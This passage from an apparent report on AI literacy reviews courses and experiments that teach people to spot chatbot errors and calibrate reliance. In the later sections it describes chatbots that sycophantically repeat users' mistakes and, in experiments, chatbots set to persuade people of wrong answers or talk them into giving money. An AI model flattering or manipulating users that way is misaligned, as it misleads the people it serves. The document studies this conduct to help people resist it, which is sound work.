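Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, each with a short classroom scenario. In the competence that deals directly with catching errors, pupils learn to evaluate "whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected," a skill that guards against rejecting good answers as well as accepting bad ones. At the basic level, they compare an AI tool's solution to a math problem with the method their teacher taught them. At the advanced level, they check several AI-written interpretations of a historical event against trusted sources and argue for the one they would put in a report.

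The intermediate scenario is about restaurants, like the Labor Department's Day 6 challenge:

1. Small groups of pupils plan a visit for a tourist coming to their hometown.
2. The teacher gives them AI-generated recommendations for local restaurants.
3. The groups compare the recommendations with other sources to find out whether any are outdated, inaccurate or invented.
4. They use their own knowledge of the town to decide whether a visitor would like the places.

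Here, unlike in the Labor Department's version, the teacher supplies the list and can check it before class. Adding a café that closed last year would make this a seeded-error exercise, with the real restaurants as correct answers that pupils should leave alone. The scenario includes neither a planted error nor a step where the teacher tells the groups what they missed.

By a generous count, six of the AILit Framework's 57 scenarios have pupils check AI output for accuracy. In one, pupils designing a geometric garden compare the dimensions AI suggests with their own calculations. Only three scenarios are about how a prompt's wording changes the result, so AILit, unlike the company courses, gives checking more room than prompting. Most of the other scenarios cover subjects such as bias, energy use, copyright and recommendation systems. One touches on sycophancy, which the Labor Department's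 course leaves out. Pupils look at screenshots of chatbots and discuss whether overly agreeable replies are meant to keep people using them.

None of the 57 scenarios tells the teacher to plant a mistake. Teachers may also feel unprepared to teach the subject. The German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), reports that only about one in three teachers used AI in 2024 and almost 40% had received training on it. But a history teacher knows enough about the French Revolution to plant an error in a summary of it, and the pupils could work from a printout.

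### Whether pupils should think well of AI

Steinbrueck, who has lectured on AI at several universities, objects that most AI literacy frameworks expect learners to have a positive attitude to AI when a neutral one would be enough. One example is AILit, in which learners "believe AI can be a powerful tool for creating positive change." On this view, a course that aims to make people believe in a product already assumes they should use it.

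The line comes from the May 2025 draft of *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, and the final version is milder. In the German edition, pupils recognize AI's potential as a possibly powerful tool. The OECD and European Union also added a "reflective" attitude, which involves questioning common assumptions about AI and testing new ones against verifiable evidence. Choosing not to use AI now counts as a responsible decision. The criticism therefore fits the draft much better than the final version, though the final version still has pupils see AI's potential.

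The dispute matters less for catching errors than it seems to. A pupil's attitude to AI may change how many answers they accept, but the tutors who judged GPT-4's labels illustrate that being warier doesn't necessarily make someone better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Lateral reading and SIFT

Many schools already teach pupils to check websites, and the best-known methods come from media literacy. One is lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what others say about whoever published it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University gave it that name after watching professional fact-checkers. The fact-checkers quickly opened new browser tabs, while historians and students tended to stay on the page and judge it by its appearance.

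SIFT turns this habit into four moves. Mike Caulfield, the University of Washington teacher who thought the Labor Department's course was solid but small, devised SIFT for the web. Some of the moves carry over to chatbots better than others.

| Move | On a web page | On a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Pause before believing or sharing the page | Works the same way |
| Investigate the source | Find out who published the page | Mostly fails, because knowing which company runs the chatbot doesn't settle whether a particular sentence is true |
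| Find better coverage | Look for a more trusted account of the same claim | Works, one claim at a time |
| Trace claims to their original context | Follow a quotation or figure back to where it first appeared | Works if the answer names a source, and exposes invented ones |

Checking a chatbot's answer can take longer than checking a web page because the reader can't rely on the publisher's reputation. Suppose a web page about a medicine and a chatbot's answer on the same subject each make ten factual claims. A reader might need two minutes to learn that a national health service publishes the page, which is a good reason to believe all ten. No publisher vouches for the chatbot's answer in that way, so the reader has to look up each claim separately, which takes half an hour at three minutes per claim. The reader also can't search for what other people think of the answer, because the chatbot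 wrote it for one person and nobody else has seen it.

A chatbot that searches the web often adds links, so readers can use part of the method again. They can open a link, check that the page supports the claim, and use ordinary lateral reading to decide whether to trust the page.

Tracing can still go wrong when the reader doesn't know what to search for. A British learner who looked up "fair use," the American rule in the AI Skills Hub course, would find many reliable pages about it and would have to notice that they described American law. SIFT also doesn't help readers catch omissions, because a missing clause leaves no claim to trace.

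SIFT is a good way to teach people to confirm a claim. It doesn't help them choose which three of ten claims to look up, because on the web a single search about the publisher often made that choice unnecessary. Checking a chatbot's answer consists mostly of making that choice.

### Free material for teachers

*Modern-day oracles or bullshit machines?* (Bergstrom and West, 2025) is a free online course by biologist Carl Bergstrom and information scientist Jevin West of the University of Washington. It is for first-year college students and also suits high schools. The course uses "bullshit" in a technical sense, to mean speech that aims to sound convincing without regard for whether it is true. This definition suits the "knowing" step because it explains why a fluent answer is no evidence of a correct one.

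*Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?* has 18 lessons of five to ten minutes each, according to its announcement, and an instructor guide with enough activities to fill an hour of class per lesson. Neither teachers nor students need a technical background. DTU, a Danish technical university that lists the course for its teachers, quotes the two professors as calling it a "when-to" and "why-not-to" course rather than a how-to course. Company courses, by contrast, mostly teach people how to get more out of a chatbot. How much practice students get in finding mistakes depends on which activities their teacher picks.

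Bergstrom and West had earlier built an exercise that comes closer to a real test, a web game called Which Face Is Real:

1. The player sees two portraits side by side, one a photograph of a real person and the other a face that AI generated.
2. The player clicks on the one that looks real.
3. The site immediately reveals whether the choice was right.
4. The player moves on to a new pair.

People have played the game tens of millions of times, so an exercise with known answers and instant feedback can reach as many people as any government program hopes to. Each pair of faces always contains one fake, so players have to tell the two apart and gain nothing by being suspicious of everything, as they might if the faces appeared singly. The game teaches people to recognize generated images, which doesn't help them catch a wrong date in a chatbot's answer. But a teacher could borrow the format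 by showing students two short answers to the same question, one with a false statement, and letting them look things up before they choose.

The University of Virginia's *Critical Evaluation of AI Outputs* is a chapter in an open textbook for university teachers. Its core competency is reviewing AI results for accuracy, relevance, bias and quality. In one suggested activity, students give the same prompt to several AI systems, or to several versions of one system, and write down which version they used. They assess each answer, then discuss how differences between versions might have affected their assessments.

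Comparing chatbots' answers helps students decide what to check. If two chatbots give different years for the same treaty, at least one is wrong, and students know which claim to look up. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because different models can repeat the same popular mistake. A teacher would need to include a question that every chatbot gets wrong, or students could leave believing that a second chatbot is an independent source.

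To keep such lessons current, the University of Virginia also recommends that teachers reassess AI tools before each semester and keep a record of problems in their field that AI used to get wrong and now gets right. Without that record, a teacher might build a lesson around a well-known error that students' chatbots no longer make. Planted errors avoid this problem because the teacher controls the text. Like the Labor Department, though, the university mixes evaluation with prompting, advising teachers to show students how to analyze results "while iteratively refining their prompts."

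### A semester on the errors of one task

Gideon Gogovi designed and taught an AI literacy course at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania in spring 2026, and describes it in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*. Students from any field spend 13 weeks producing a literature review, a survey of what published studies have found on a question. They use AI throughout and learn which errors it tends to make at each stage.

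| Stage | Typical error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding one paper | A citation that doesn't exist, or a statistic that isn't in the paper | Open the paper and find the page |
| Sorting many papers into groups | Papers placed together because they share keywords, though they measured different things | Compare what each study measured and in whom, and independently re-sort a random quarter of the papers |
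| Looking for gaps in the research | A claim that a gap exists or matters, without support | Search the literature independently |
| Writing the review | False agreement that smooths over a real dispute | Evaluate every factual claim in the AI's draft |

A general warning that chatbots hallucinate would cover the first row at best. In the grouping error, every paper is real and there is no false sentence to look up. The mistake only appears when someone asks whether, for example, two studies of "engagement" measured the same thing.

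Students also learn to verify every reference that a general chatbot produces from memory, but only a quarter of the items that a specialized tool extracts from papers it can access. Gogovi supports this with published error rates of 30–50% for a chatbot's bibliographic details. That range comes from two 2023 papers, so it is probably too high for current models, but the rule of checking more where a tool is known to fail doesn't depend on the exact number.

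For reading a difficult paper, the students follow a fixed order:

1. Read the abstract without AI.
2. Examine the tables and figures.
3. Read the introduction and conclusion.
4. Ask AI to explain the unfamiliar methods and terms.
5. Read the methods and results with those explanations at hand.
6. Write down conclusions, and only then read an AI summary to see whether it agrees.

The last step matters most for catching errors. It has the same design as the reliance experiments in which people answer before they see the AI's advice. A student who has already concluded that a drug had no effect will notice if the summary reports a benefit, while one who read the summary first might look for that benefit in the paper.

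The lesson on types of hallucinations comes late, after students have used AI for weeks and run into invented citations themselves. Gogovi found that they engaged with it more deeply than they would have at the start. This is one instructor's impression, without a comparison class, but it fits the results of the life-support simulation.

In every assignment, students log each use of AI, recording the tool and its version, the prompt, the output, how they checked it, what share of it was wrong and how they corrected it. One of the four grading criteria is whether they independently confirmed claims, citations and statistics. At the end, they write the methods section of their review without AI-generated text. Students who had let AI manage the process tended to describe their own checks vaguely or inaccurately.

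Prompting and checking also overlap in the logs. Over the semester, students' prompts became more specific, and the students reported fewer errors. Some prompts asked for page numbers next to each finding, which makes a claim quicker to confirm. Lessons on prompting can therefore help people check if they teach prompts whose answers are easy to verify. But students also practiced checking all semester, so it is unclear from the logs how much of the improvement came from better prompts.

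The course's effect on students' ability to catch errors is unknown. Their confidence in detecting hallucinations rose from 2.88 to 4.08 on a five-point scale, and their self-rated ability to verify outputs rose from 3.08 to 4.08. Confidence is poor evidence of skill, as Shaw and Nave's chatbot users showed. Gogovi acknowledges that the survey doesn't measure competence directly and that the study had no comparison group.

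### Scores and costs

On the yardstick, these marks are minimums for the first three columns, since teachers can do more than the published material describes.

| Step | AILit scenarios | Washington course | Virginia chapter | Lehigh course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Shows | States | States | Practises |
| Deciding | Practises | States | No mark | Practises |
| Finding | Practises | Depends on the activities chosen | Practises | Practises |
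| Confirming | Practises | Depends on the activities chosen | States | Tests with feedback |
| Acting | Practises | Depends on the activities chosen | No mark | Tests with feedback |

AILit's mark for deciding comes from a scenario in which pupils set checkpoints while AI helps them with a public campaign. Lehigh's course is the first here to reach the top level on any step, because an instructor grades both the checking and the finished review. It doesn't reach that level on finding errors because it includes no planted ones. If a student's log records no mistakes, the AI may have made none or the student may have missed them, and the instructor can't tell which without repeating the checks. Giving the whole class the same AI summary of a paper, with one false statistic added, would show which students catch the error.

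Excluding homework, the course takes nearly 35 hours, about 30 times as long as the Labor Department's text messages. Students complained that the weekly assignments were too long, and some thought shorter ones would have taught them as much. Still, 73% rated the course very or extremely valuable. An instructor and a teaching assistant ran it for fewer than 30 students. At 30 students a class, Britain would need more than 330,000 classes to reach its target of 10 million workers.

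All that effort covers one task. A student who can spot a false consensus in a literature review has not learned which errors a chatbot typically makes on a tax return or a rental contract. Someone would have to work out those errors stage by stage, but only once for each task. An accountants' association could publish a one-page table for tax returns that clients could use without taking a course.

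## Trials of short texts and warnings

Several research teams have tested whether brief, inexpensive material, such as a one-page guide or a warning printed under a chatbot's reply, changes how people treat an AI's answers. Two of the experiments, one in Estonia and one in the United States, used advice from a real chatbot. Both measured under-reliance as well as over-reliance, which makes it possible to tell whether people got better at judging answers or just rejected more of them.

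### Four minutes of reading in Estonia

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, invited 72 Estonian high schools to take part, and ten did. The researchers randomly gave each final-year pupil one of two texts. The control text described what ChatGPT is and what it does well. The full text began the same way and then covered four more subjects:

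- how ChatGPT works, by predicting the next word
- how to write a good prompt, and common mistakes in prompts
- where ChatGPT fails, with screenshots of invented facts and wrong sums, and why its confident tone hides the errors
- what to do about it, which was to ask more than once, ask for the reasoning, and verify facts in other sources

This is roughly what a short AI literacy program teaches. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text, less than half as long as one daily lesson in the Labor Department's text-message course takes.

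They then solved eight puzzles from the Kangaroo mathematics competition, written for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Pupils decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and if they declined, they picked from four other answers. They had no time limit.

The full text suited the test well. Its readers had just learned that ChatGPT can fail at simple logic, and one of the screenshots showed ChatGPT failing a puzzle from the same archive. The errors were also visible on the page. One puzzle gave four people's ages as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's solution gave one person's age as 6. In another, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams.

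The published percentages convert into these counts:

| | Control text (17 pupils) | Full text (19 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 48 of 76 (63.2%) |
| Rejected right advice (under-reliance) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) | 28 of 76 (36.8%) |
| Accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) |
| Rejected wrong advice | 30 of 68 (44.1%) | 39 of 76 (51.3%) |
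| Correct decisions | 85 of 136 (62.5%) | 87 of 152 (57.2%) |

Pupils who read the full text accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than the control group, but they rejected right answers almost twice as often, so a smaller share of their decisions was correct. Neither group did much better than the 50% a pupil would have scored by accepting every answer.

### What happened to discrimination

Calculating *d′* from the shares of wrong and right advice that each group rejected helps show whether the text improved pupils' judgment or only made them more suspicious.

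- Control text: *d′* = Φ⁻¹(0.441) − Φ⁻¹(0.191) = −0.148 − (−0.874) ≈ 0.73
- Full text: *d′* = Φ⁻¹(0.513) − Φ⁻¹(0.368) = 0.033 − (−0.336) ≈ 0.37

In one model, a pupil finds each answer more or less suspicious and rejects it if it seems suspicious enough. Wrong answers seem more suspicious on average, but many right answers seem just as suspicious as wrong ones. *d′* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Under this model, a pupil with a *d′* of 0.73 who saw one right answer and one wrong answer side by side would pick out the wrong one about 70% of the time. A pupil with a *d′* of 0.37 would do so about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

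These figures come from each group's pooled answers, because four right and four wrong answers are too few to calculate a meaningful *d′* for each pupil. The text made pupils reject more advice, both right and wrong, without making them better at telling the two apart.

Puppart and Aru are reasonably hesitant to attribute the result to a general aversion to ChatGPT, since that should also have reduced over-reliance. If the full text had only made pupils warier, and they could still tell right advice from wrong as well as the control group, they would have rejected about 65% of the wrong advice, or 50 of 76 wrong answers. They rejected 39, so either their judgment also got a little worse or the gap is due to chance.

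Pupils who took longer over a decision were more likely to reject ChatGPT's advice, whether it was wrong (a correlation of −0.41 between time taken and acceptance) or right (0.35 between time taken and rejection). The full text didn't make pupils take longer. Those given it spent 1.56 minutes on each decision, compared with 1.64 for the control group.

Pupils who rejected wrong advice also usually failed to find the right answer. Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong advice 69 times and then found the right answer 22 times. Picking at random from the four remaining options would have produced about 17 right answers. In the clock puzzle, 18 pupils rejected ChatGPT's answer, and 17 of them then chose another wrong one. A lesson about ChatGPT doesn't teach pupils how to solve the puzzles themselves.

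Pupils who read the full text were more likely to say they now knew how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but their ratings of how well they knew its limitations were barely higher than the control group's. Puppart and Aru suggest that the pupils may already have known about the limitations. If so, they accepted about half of the chatbot's mistakes despite knowing that it makes them.

### How little 36 pupils can show

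The trial is too small to show whether the text reduced over-reliance. If the text had no effect, a difference as large as the one between 55.9% and 48.7% would appear by chance almost half the time. The data are compatible with anything from a 27-percentage-point reduction in over-reliance to a 13-point increase. A trial would need about 500 pupils to reliably detect an effect of the observed size.

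The evidence for a rise in under-reliance is firmer. A difference that large would appear by chance about one time in 40 if there were no real effect. But its size is uncertain, and the data are compatible with a rise of anywhere from 2 to 33 points. Two puzzles also account for 31 of the 41 times pupils in either group rejected correct advice, so a different set of four correct answers might have produced a smaller increase.

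The fall in *d′* from 0.73 to 0.37 could easily be chance too. The margin of error on the difference would be about 0.6 either way even if every decision were independent, an assumption that overstates the precision. So the trial found no sign of an improvement, but it doesn't show that reading about ChatGPT damages people's judgment.

Puppart and Aru understandably excluded five pupils who spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, since they wanted to know how the text affects people who read it. But they applied this rule only to the full-text group, so the two groups were no longer strictly random. If anything, the exclusion should have favored the full text by removing its least attentive readers.

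The pupils took part in October 2024, and newer models make far fewer mistakes on school puzzles than GPT-4o did, so extra suspicion would now reduce the accuracy of pupils' decisions more. Suppose pupils accepted and rejected advice at the same rates as in the trial, but ChatGPT was right nine times out of ten. The control group would then make 77% correct decisions and the readers of the full text 62%, a gap of 15 points instead of 5. People probably adjust to a better model, so the true gap might be smaller than 15 points, but it would clearly still grow.

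### Earlier studies that found gains

Two studies before the Estonian trial had found better results for short texts. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied people who relied on a machine learning model under covariate shift, which means that the model is used on cases that differ from its training data. For example, a model trained on city house prices might be used to price farms. Puppart and Aru report that a short text warning people that the model performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance.

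That study dates from the year before ChatGPT's launch, and its system made predictions instead of holding a conversation. Its warning was also much more specific than a list of things chatbots get wrong. People who know that a model does badly on one kind of case can check those cases and trust the rest, without being any better at finding errors. No rule that simple separated ChatGPT's four wrong answers from its four right ones in the Estonian test.

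The other encouraging study is a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel with a five-minute AI literacy text. According to Puppart and Aru, the text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students, as a good lesson should. This is the strongest evidence for short texts. But Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot they already use for homework. The students were also older than the Estonian pupils. The Estonian study had only 36 pupils, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A large trial with a current chatbot would provide better evidence than either study.

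### A warning beside the answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested an even shorter text, a disclaimer at the end of each answer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". They recruited 400 American crowdworkers and analyzed responses from 397. Each person attempted two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars.

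For every question, participants answered on their own, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was equally likely to be right or wrong. A quarter of participants saw it as GPT-4o had written it, and the others saw one of three versions:

- the advice with the disclaimer added
- the advice with red highlighting on words the model had been unsure of
- the advice with the conclusion left out, so that participants had to work it out from the reasoning

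The table shows the results on the logic questions when participants' first answers differed from the advice. The *d′* values are calculated from the first two columns.

| Version of the advice | Took right advice | Resisted wrong advice | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

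On these questions, the disclaimer did better than the Estonian text. People who saw it resisted more wrong advice and took slightly more right advice. It was also the only version in which following wrong advice raised people's confidence less than following right advice did. The highlighting and the missing conclusion mainly made people follow the advice less often, right or wrong.

In the jar task, the disclaimer no longer had an advantage. It made people warier of the AI's advice but no better at judging it. If moving more than halfway toward the AI's number counts as following it, people who saw plain advice followed 80% of the helpful estimates and resisted 39% of the unhelpful ones. With the disclaimer, they followed 74% and resisted 47%. Their ability to tell helpful estimates from unhelpful ones, measured by *d′*, was almost the same without the disclaimer (0.56) as with it (0.57).

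The results may differ between the tasks partly because a reminder can prompt someone to reread a logic question but can't help them count beans hidden in a photograph. The disclaimer's timing may also have helped, because people read it while deciding, whereas the Estonian pupils read all their warnings before the first puzzle.

But the evidence for the disclaimer is weak. Bo and colleagues compared three versions with plain advice, once on the logic questions and three times on the jars, using a different definition of following the advice each time. That makes 12 comparisons of their overall measure, which weighs how often people followed good advice against how often they followed bad advice. Only the disclaimer's gain on the logic questions was significant. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 25, so one such result in 12 comparisons is not very surprising.

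The researchers conclude that the interventions "generally fail to improve appropriate reliance." Puppart and Aru cite the study as showing that disclaimers reduce both kinds of mistake, but they leave out the results for the jars.

The effect of a disclaimer may also wear off. Bo and colleagues expect it to work best on new users or in short sessions, because people learn to ignore a warning that never changes. Their participants saw it four times, far fewer than the thousands of times a year that a daily chatbot user would see it.

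### Telling people to be skeptical

Many courses also tell learners to be skeptical of AI. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested that advice in an experiment that TRR 318, a research center in Paderborn, Germany, described in 2025. Some of the 131 participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, while others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone did the task once on their own and again, at least a day later, with labels they believed came from an AI.

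The experimenters had made up the labels. About 90% were right at first, then the share fell in steps to 45% and later returned to 90%. Before starting, all participants learned that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. Half also read that they should stay cautious, that human intuition is a useful guide to the AI's errors, and that they should decide for themselves when to rely on it.

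"Our instruction to be skeptical surprisingly did not help," Peters told TRR 318. The labels improved people's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart by about the same amount in both groups, raising *d′*, a measure of that ability, by 0.85 with the skeptical instruction and 0.89 without it. The small difference came from the correct labels, which helped the skeptical group slightly less. That effect was statistically significant, while wrong labels hurt both groups about equally, with no significant difference between them.

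So skepticism did slight harm and had no clear benefit, much like the text in Estonia. But the comparison group had also heard that the AI makes mistakes, so the experiment compared a stronger warning with a mild one and doesn't show what would happen to people who had received no warning. The labels also came without reasons, so participants had no faulty argument to spot and could only compare each label with their own impression of the image.

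Participants noticed when the labels got worse and reported less trust during that period. According to TRR 318, their trust did not fully recover when the labels improved. Yet they sorted images about as well after the bad period as before it, so their reported trust was a poor measure of how much the labels helped them.

### Warning people off certain questions

Deciding whether to ask a chatbot is easier to teach than finding its mistakes. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tried to teach that decision to Australian adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. They developed the materials with six members of the public, which is one of the better ways to make sure people without specialist knowledge can follow them.

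One group watched an animation lasting 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Another looked through seven images, which included examples of questions to ask ChatGPT and questions to avoid. The control group saw an infographic about healthy eating. Participants then rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT seven health questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). Four were general, such as "What is gout?" Three called for clinical judgment, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for his gout.

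Ayre and colleagues analyzed the answers of 592 people.

| Average rating | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would ask the lower-risk questions | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Would ask the higher-risk questions | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (out of 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (out of 5) | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |

This change was more selective than the one in Estonia. The animation nearly doubled the gap between the two kinds of question, from 0.77 to 1.52 points. Trust fell overall, but people were as willing as before to ask harmless questions, such as what gout is. The materials gave people a category to be careful about, as Chiang and Yin's warning did, which may be why the caution didn't spread to everything.

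The result is good evidence that people can learn a rule in a few minutes and apply it to examples straight afterward. But the trial did not test whether people catch errors, because nobody in it saw an answer from ChatGPT. Someone who learned to avoid asking about corticosteroids might still believe an invented fact about gout. Participants also only stated what they intended to do, and Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on their intentions.

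Whether the new caution is an improvement depends on how good the chatbot is. The key messages reflect what ChatGPT could do between late 2023 and May 2024. If a newer model interprets blood tests well, a person who avoids asking about one loses useful help, at least when a doctor is hard to reach. A trial that measures only intentions would count this under-reliance as success. The animation would need updating as models change, which is cheaper than retraining teachers but easy to forget.

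The animation worked better than the images on every measure that the materials affected. It may be the better format, but its viewers also had to stay on the page for the full 3 minutes and 40 seconds, while those who saw the images could leave after one minute. Ayre and colleagues considered placing such material on social media, where viewers can leave at any time. They suggest using shorter videos and humor to keep people watching, or showing the animation in places such as doctors' offices, where people have time to finish it.

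## Trials of workshops and prompting lessons

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a workshop with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. Unlike the trials above, this one gave participants practice with a chatbot before testing them.

### Two hours of practice in France

The workshop began with how LLMs write text and why a fluent answer can still be incomplete or wrong. After a class discussion of common problems in chatbot answers, small groups did prompting exercises on subjects that would not come up in the test. In each exercise, the group:

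1. read a goal and a ready-made prompt
2. predicted whether the prompt would get a good enough answer
3. sent the prompt to the chatbot and judged the reply against the goal
4. rewrote the prompt or asked a further question if the reply fell short

Two days later, 116 pupils spent 90 minutes on six science problems, with a chatbot that usually ran GPT-4o mini. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. The problems were on paper so that pupils couldn't paste them into the chatbot. Each came with a suggested prompt, but half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils. They could use the prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's answer, asked more questions if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

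| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The clearest change was that trained pupils who had accepted a vague prompt were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question. Among these pupils, follow-up questions were associated with answers about 5 points better out of 20. There was no such association among the other pupils.

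Trained pupils also rejected more of the vague prompts while accepting almost as many of the good ones. This may reflect better judgment of prompts, but the evidence is thin. Clerc and colleagues calculated *d′* for telling good prompts from vague ones and got 0.53 for trained pupils and 0.28 for untrained pupils, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Untrained pupils scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it, while trained pupils scored no lower.

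The trained pupils' verdicts on the chatbot's answers depended more on whether the prompt had been good. The researchers take this as a sign of more accurate judgment, because they had checked separately that vague prompts tended to produce poor answers. But to protect the pupils' privacy, they did not collect the conversations, so they couldn't compare each verdict with the answer the pupil saw. A pupil who correctly rated a good answer to a vague prompt would have looked like a poor judge.

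The gain in final scores was about one point out of 20. The researchers compared the two groups' rankings and found that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 25. Comparing the average scores instead, using the published spread, raises that to about one time in ten. Both groups earned only a little over half the marks with a chatbot available.

### What the French study leaves open

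The school's timetable determined which classes took the workshop, so the two groups may have differed from the start, for instance in science ability. Roughly a quarter of the trained pupils (27) missed the test. Trained pupils had to attend on two days near the end of the school year, and the others on only one, so the trained group may have lost more of its less committed pupils.

The kind of error matters more for this report's question, because the weak answers came from vague prompts, not planted falsehoods. Suppose a problem asks why a boat floats higher in the sea than in a lake, and the suggested prompt asks only why boats float. The chatbot's answer may be true and still miss the point, which a pupil can notice by checking it against the problem sheet. The sheet would not help if the chatbot answered the right question but got the density of seawater wrong.

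Clerc and colleagues state that their workshop left out checking facts against outside sources, detecting sycophancy and deciding when not to use AI. On the yardstick, groups practised knowing when they predicted which requests would go badly, and finding and acting when they judged and repaired the replies. They did not practise deciding which claims to check or confirming them.

### Lessons about sycophancy

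A follow-up question helps only if the chatbot's next answer is better than its last. By then the user's mistakes may be part of the conversation, and a sycophantic model may repeat them. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether lessons on this problem help.

Researchers recruited 60 adults in Australia, Britain, Ireland and the United States who had little experience with chatbots. Their average age was 50, so they were closer than pupils are to the people public programs aim to reach. Each person did four tasks, two before the lessons and two after. In each task, they ranked items for survival in an imagined emergency alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. The researchers did not give GPT-4o the experts' ranking.

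All 60 participants watched a short video on AI literacy that included a warning about sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them five general tips for writing clear, well-structured prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for the AI agreeing with them and got five different strategies, including leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and asking for evidence.

The researchers scored each ranking by how well its top six places matched the experts', with the highest places counting most. In the standard version of this measure, called NDCG, an item in place *i* has a weight of 1/log₂(*i* + 1), so first place counts 1, second 0.63 and sixth 0.36. Dividing the weighted total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

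People's first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts would have left out. Each extra wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the chatbot's advice. The more of a user's errors the chatbot repeated, the worse the user's final ranking was.

After the sycophancy lessons, the chatbot was less likely to copy a user's wrong item into the same place on its own list. The odds of this fell by about three quarters compared with the change in the other group. For example, if a user wrongly put a bottle of whisky third, the chatbot was much less likely to put it third too. But the whisky was just as likely to appear somewhere on the chatbot's list, and people's final rankings were no more accurate.

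With 60 people, the study can't rule out a useful effect on repeated errors. The data are consistent with the lessons halving the odds that a user's error carried over, but also with more than doubling them. Some of the improvement may also be due to chance. Before the lessons, the chatbot followed the order of users' wrong items more closely in the sycophancy group than in the other group, and an unusually high figure tends to fall when measured again.

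Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may repeat users' items partly because they are already in the conversation, which could happen even if it had no tendency to please. If so, asking it to be critical won't remove the problem, since the wrong items are still there. Asking for the chatbot's ranking before mentioning one's own might work better. The researchers have not yet analyzed which strategies people used, so some may have watched the advice and ignored it.

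### What separates the lessons that changed behavior

The French workshop gave pupils practice, whereas the adults ranking survival items watched videos and the Estonian pupils read a text. Practice is the obvious explanation for the difference in results, and other research gives it some support. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice (2026)* reports that, in an introductory programming course, lessons that required more thinking led to larger and longer-lasting gains in how students wrote prompts.

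Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a game with 274 American adults. About half played a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers, chose the better of two replies, and saw their score change after each choice. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Afterward, a chatbot tried to get money from participants or steer them to a particular hotel. The odds that it succeeded were 42% lower among those who had played the game.

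That was a change in behavior, but the measure counts any resistance as success, and participants never had to notice a false statement. In one scenario the chatbot asked for donations to Save the Children, and refusing an honest request from a real charity is little evidence of good judgment.

The outcomes in the French study were also easier to change than those in the Estonian one. A pupil can ask a follow-up question out of habit, without knowing what is wrong with the first answer. To reject wrong answers and keep right ones, a pupil needs some reason to think a particular answer is wrong. The French workshop taught and tested the habit, while Puppart and Aru tested the harder skill after four minutes of reading. We therefore can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference in results came from practice.

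Feedback might also teach people to catch model errors, and Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, the chatbot defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how persuasive it had become.

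When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had been wrong all four times persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the accurate chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, so participants did not learn to distrust the inaccurate chatbot.

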